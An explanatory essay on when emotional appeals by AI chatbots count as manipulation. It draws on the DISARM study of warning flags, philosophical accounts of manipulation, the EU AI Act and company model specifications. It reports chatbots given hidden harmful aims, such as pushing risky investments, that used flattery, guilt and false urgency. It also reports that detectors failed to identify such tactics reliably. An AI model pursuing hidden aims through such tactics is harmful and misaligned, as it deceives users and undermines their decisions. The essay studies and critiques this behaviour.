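*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, October 2026) tested warnings against a chatbot that used emotional tactics. In the study, 488 Americans asked the chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, for advice on a subject such as money or privacy. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering people towards high-risk investments. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority.

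About half of the participants saw flags for manipulation. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the tactic's name, how it might be affecting the participant, and its hidden aim.

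Flags reduced how far people moved towards the belief the chatbot was promoting from 15.3 points to 3.3 on a 100-point scale. With flags, people also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (by 0.84 standard deviations) and were less inclined to act on its advice (by 0.52). As in the research on suspicion, opinions of the source fell further than willingness to act on its advice. People became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs with or without flags.

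After reading the flags, people challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of their messages. They disputed its advice in 28.4% and showed no resistance in 40.5%. Those who went along with it more often also tended to move further towards its view, though they may already have agreed with it.

It is unclear from the study which part of the tool helped. The flags revealed the chatbot's aim as well as its tactics, and in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing both aim and method was enough to halve persuasion. Some participants may also have reported less change because the notice made changing their minds look gullible. Because every chatbot in the study was manipulative, the results do not show whether flags would also make people reject good advice. Flagging the charity's chatbot for "emotional pressure" might discourage a donor from helping a child whose story was true.

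#### The problem of finding the tactics

The flags in the study were accurate because the chatbot supplied them. Before each reply, the researchers had it write down the tactic it planned to use and its aim, and the tool displayed that plan. A real manipulator would not disclose its tactics, so a working tool would have to recognise them from the text.

Smith and colleagues tried this but gave up after a language model's labels for the tactics and aims in 100 replies agreed with those of two human readers barely more often than chance (kappa between .01 and .11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The earlier finding by Shen and colleagues that scores for manipulation hardly track how far people's beliefs move suggests that even a better detector might flag the wrong replies. When they asked language models to predict the change in belief directly, the predictions tracked it more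 closely, with correlations of about .3 to .5. A tool built on such predictions would warn people when they were likely to be persuaded, whether or not the persuasion was fair.

The two human readers in the DISARM study were researchers on the project and knew the list of tactics. They still agreed only moderately about which replies used those tactics, with a kappa between .35 and .49.

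## When an emotional appeal is manipulation in fact

Two researchers who had studied the same list of tactics still often disagreed about which of a chatbot's replies used them. To decide who was right, we need to know what makes an appeal manipulative, regardless of what its audience thinks of it.

Audiences can mistake a fair appeal for manipulation, and they can also fail to notice real manipulation. In research on nudges, people saw a nudge as more manipulative when they opposed the policy behind it, although their opinion of the policy does not change how the nudge works. On Reddit, people debated with an invented trauma counsellor and had no reason to suspect a trick. The table gives examples of fair and unfair appeals that audiences did and did not find manipulative. For now, "fair" means the claims are true and the feeling is in proportion to them.

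| | The audience feels manipulated | The audience does not feel manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| **Fair appeal** | Amina is a real patient and the charity describes her accurately, but a reader thinks it is exploiting her. | A clinic accurately describes what measles can do, and a parent finds the warning useful. |
| **Unfair appeal** | A companion app pleads "I need you!" to stop a user leaving, and the user sees through it. | The charity invents Amina, and a donor believes in her. |

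A questionnaire on inferred manipulative intent can tell the charity which column a reader belongs in, but not which row.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers have tried to define manipulation without relying on how the target feels. Their definitions are easier to compare on particular cases, such as these:

- **A true warning.** A clinic tells parents, "Measles can inflame a child's lungs or brain, and some children die of it."
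- **Undeserved guilt.** The charity tells donors, "Children like Amina go hungry because people like you look away." The donors did nothing to cause her hunger.
- **An invented victim.** The charity makes Amina up, presents her as real, and spends the donations on real children.

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups: bypassing reason, trickery, and pressure.

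#### Bypassing reason

A strict definition would count an appeal as manipulation only if it changed what people do without giving them anything to think about, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people imagine. Almost no charity appeal does that, so this definition would excuse nearly everything. In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a looser definition of manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of.

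The clinic's warning is not manipulative by this definition, because a parent can see what it says and why it frightens her. Inventing a victim is manipulative, because a donor cannot easily discover that Amina does not exist. But the accusation against donors does not count as manipulation, because it is obviously meant to make them feel guilty. Noggle himself raises the objection that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are usually obvious to the target, yet people still call them manipulation.

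Another definition counts every influence that works by something other than reasons as manipulation. The clinic's warning would then be suspect if the parent already knew the facts and the leaflet only made her feel them, and so would asking a bully to imagine being the victim. Few people would accept that. A defender could reply that emotions are sometimes part of reasoning, but would then have to say which emotional appeals are reasonable, which the definition was supposed to settle.

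"Bypassing" also poorly describes what happens to the donor who believes Amina is real. She is told that a child is in need, concludes that forty dollars would help, and gives. Her reasoning is good, and the charity's plan depends on it. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators generally exploit people's ability to respond to reasons instead of bypassing it.

#### Trickery

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, started from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions can each go wrong in their own way. A belief goes wrong when it is false, an emotion when it doesn't fit the situation, and attention when someone dwells on what matters less to the choice. On Noggle's account, manipulating people means trying to make them go wrong in one of these ways.

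The clinic's warning is acceptable because some fear is appropriate to a disease that kills children. The warning would become trickery if the clinic used a photograph to suggest that most children with measles need a ventilator. Inventing Amina is trickery because it makes the donor believe she exists, although the donor's sympathy would be appropriate if she did.

The accusation against donors is trickery if it makes them feel guilty for causing a famine they did not cause. Guilt about failing to help is a harder case. Noggle allows that making people feel guilty may not be manipulative if what they plan to do is seriously immoral. If well-off people have a duty to give, which readers could dispute, the charity could fairly write, "You could have helped, and so far you haven't." It still could not claim that they caused Amina's hunger.

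Philosophers disagree about whose standard of "inappropriate" counts. Noggle and Claudia Mills use the sender's standard, so a fundraiser who believes that donors cause hunger is mistaken but not manipulative. Jason Hanna uses an objective standard, under which the same fundraiser is manipulative. The sender's standard seems better for deciding whom to blame, and the objective one for deciding which letters to stop.

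Keith Dowding's conditions for democratic debate are stricter still, because they rule out appeals to emotions that the persuader does not share. A hired copywriter who feels nothing for Amina would break this condition even if every word of the letter were true. That seems too strict for fundraising, where a donor needs accurate facts more than a copywriter who is moved by them.

#### Pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) describe a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor. Faden, Beauchamp and King place such cases between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which leaves no reasonable choice.

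By this account, the clinic does nothing wrong, because it reports a danger and does not create one for parents who refuse. The charity that blames its donors exerts some pressure, since it makes them feel bad and offers relief for forty dollars. The pressure is mild in a letter, which they can throw away, and greater if a fundraiser says the same thing on their doorstep. Inventing a victim involves no pressure. Most philosophers who write about pressure can accept this, because they claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

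| Appeal | Is it hidden influence? | Is it trickery? | Is it pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True warning about measles | No | No | No |
| Blaming donors for Amina's hunger | No | Yes, at least if the writer knows they did not cause it | Yes, but mild |
| Invented victim | Yes | Yes | No |

Defining manipulation as trickery gives the most plausible answer in all three cases, but it doesn't easily account for nagging and sulking, which need not involve any false belief or misplaced feeling. Joel Rudinow and several later philosophers therefore count either trickery or pressure as manipulation. This covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. In 2025, Noggle suggested that both lead people to make mistakes, because pressure gets them to act against their better judgment. Shlomo Cohen doubts any definition will work, and thinks influences are manipulative to different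 degrees, with no sharp boundary.

Philosophers still disagree about what makes an appeal manipulative, but the charity can check each draft both for feelings that the facts do not support and for penalties for saying no.

### Can a feeling be part of good reasoning?

The trickery account assumes that an emotion can be right or wrong for a situation. If emotions did nothing but influence people, a true story about Amina would be no better than an invented one that influenced them just as strongly.

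The case for emotional appeals begins with the idea that emotions, rather like beliefs, can be accurate or inaccurate. Fear presents something as dangerous, and guilt presents something as one's own fault. A parent who knows that measles can kill but feels no concern may be missing something that a frightening leaflet can supply without telling her any new facts.

Critics answer that the leaflet would frighten the parent just as much if it were false. Suppose an opponent of vaccination prints an equally moving story about a child whom a vaccine supposedly injured. Both leaflets arouse fear for a child, and the parent can't tell from that fear which danger is real. Mills makes a similar point about manipulators, who treat reasons as "causal levers" and don't mind using a bad one if it works. Logic textbooks call the resulting mistake the fallacy of appeal to emotion, which means accepting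 a conclusion because of a feeling that has no bearing on whether the conclusion is true.

Defenders of emotional appeals can reply that an invented statistic also persuades people who believe it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made AI models more persuasive also made their factual claims less accurate. Defenders can argue that this doesn't make citing facts manipulative, because the fault lies in the false claim, whether it's presented as a number or a story.

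The critics' best answer is that people can check a number more easily than a feeling. A true story about a child who died of measles, like the story of Amina's quick recovery, can mislead a parent about how common such cases are. The parent could compare a stated death rate with official figures, but she has no similar standard for judging how afraid she should be.

This is a good reason to print the death rate beside the story, but not to remove the story. The two sides are partly answering different questions. The critics are right that the parent should not believe the leaflet just because it frightened her, since a feeling is poor evidence that a claim is true. The defenders are also right that once she has good evidence that measles can kill, her fear can help her grasp how much that matters. An appeal commits the fallacy when it uses the feeling in place of the evidence.

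That suggests the charity can test its letters by asking whether a typical donor would still find her feeling appropriate if she knew everything the staff know. If Amina is real, the donor should still feel sympathy after visiting the clinic, but her sympathy would turn to anger if she learned that Amina was invented. Guilt about causing Amina's hunger would disappear once donors learned what did cause it.

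#### A true letter from a careless sender

The test applies to the letter, not to the people who send it. A charity could try a hundred letters, mail whichever raised the most, and never ask whether it was accurate. Even if that letter happened to be fair, Michael Klenk would call the charity manipulative, because he thinks manipulators are people who do not care whether their methods show the audience a good reason to act.

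Klenk's view is useful for assessing automated systems, which may have no intentions. Noggle gives the example of an algorithm that tries out many versions of a website and keeps the ones that increase purchases or votes. It could end up with tactics that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. One explanation is that its designers took too little care to rule such tactics out. A charity that tests its letters can avoid the same fault by discarding inaccurate drafts before it tests which letter raises the most money.

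### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, wrote a definition for text produced by AI. An output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
2. It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
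3. It is likely to undermine people's independence of mind or the quality of their decision-making.

Rational persuasion also meets the first condition, but it works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The definition does not mention what the AI or its developer intended, so it avoids the puzzle about machines without intentions.

El-Sayed and colleagues then separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to decide, and manipulation always involves some. Outcome harm is any bad result that follows, and honest persuasion can cause it too. In one of their examples, sound arguments persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the person develops an eating disorder.

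The charity's letter about an invented victim is the reverse case. If the donations pay for real children's treatment, the outcome may be good for everyone, including a donor who is glad to have given, but she has still based her decision on a lie. Most philosophers would say that this counts against the letter even if the good it does outweighs the wrong. The charity has a weak excuse for the lie, since it has thousands of real patients to write about.

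El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm partly because harmful outcomes are sometimes hard to foresee. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Gaslighting, by contrast, damages people's judgment regardless of what they do afterward.

They treat emotion inconsistently. They count only exaggerated or invented dangers as fearmongering, as Akbulut and colleagues later did with appeals to fear. But they discuss guilt appeals under manipulative strategies without distinguishing deserved from undeserved guilt. Elsewhere they write that good reasoning takes relevant emotional information into account, which implies that an appeal to deserved guilt could be rational persuasion.

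Their second condition is also hard to apply to a true story. A photograph of one child may exploit a mental shortcut if it moves people more than the figure of 4,000 does, yet it also gives them accurate information. Whether the photograph meets the condition then depends on whether it makes their decision worse. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations often mix rational persuasion with manipulation, as when a fitness coach cites good evidence about exercise and also shames a client about their body.

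### What current rules allow

The main rules on AI and manipulation differ on whether a bad process alone is enough to forbid an appeal. To apply these rules to the three appeals, we can suppose that the clinic's and the charity's chatbots make them.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique substantially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone.

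The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission adopted its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which explain how it interprets the prohibitions. Radel-Cormann, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, notes that the guidelines are not binding. They distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotion as well as reason if it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to choose.

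The clinic's warning is plainly lawful persuasion. Inventing a victim is deceptive and would lead many people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, but losing forty dollars is probably not significant harm. Article 5 might not cover it unless the chatbot persuaded someone to give away their savings or the harm to donors as a group was large enough. Laws against fraud could still apply. The accusation against donors is even less likely to do enough harm to be covered by Article 5.

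#### Company rules

*Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. It allows Claude to appeal to someone's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. This is close to the trickery account. Claude could give the clinic's warning, but it could not sincerely tell donors that they caused Amina's hunger or that an invented child was real, even if doing so harmed no one. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules and accepts that this makes behaviour less predictable, so Claude has to decide in each conversation which emotions are relevant.

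The Model Spec is the equivalent document for the models behind ChatGPT. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) commits to not letting anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. The Model Spec also tells models not to steer users to pursue the model's own agenda, for instance by psychological manipulation. But it has no general test for when an emotional appeal is acceptable, and its rule about a model's own agenda doesn't cover a charity's agenda.

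A separate section from the same month discourages language that could make users emotionally reliant on the assistant, which would rule out most pleas for them to stay. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe further revisions in December 2025 and August 2026 but list no change to the rules on manipulation.

This table shows how the rules would probably apply:

| Appeal by a chatbot | Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
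|---|---|---|---|
| True warning about measles | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Blaming donors for Amina's hunger | Probably not banned, because the harm is small | Not allowed, because the accusation is inaccurate | Unclear; not allowed if it counts as manipulation on a large scale |
| Invented victim presented as real | Probably not banned for small gifts; banned if significant harm is likely | Not allowed | Probably not allowed, as manipulation on a large scale |

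The company documents state how models should behave, but models may not comply. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. In the persuasion experiments, models from several companies followed instructions to pursue hidden aims, and some used guilt and false urgency.
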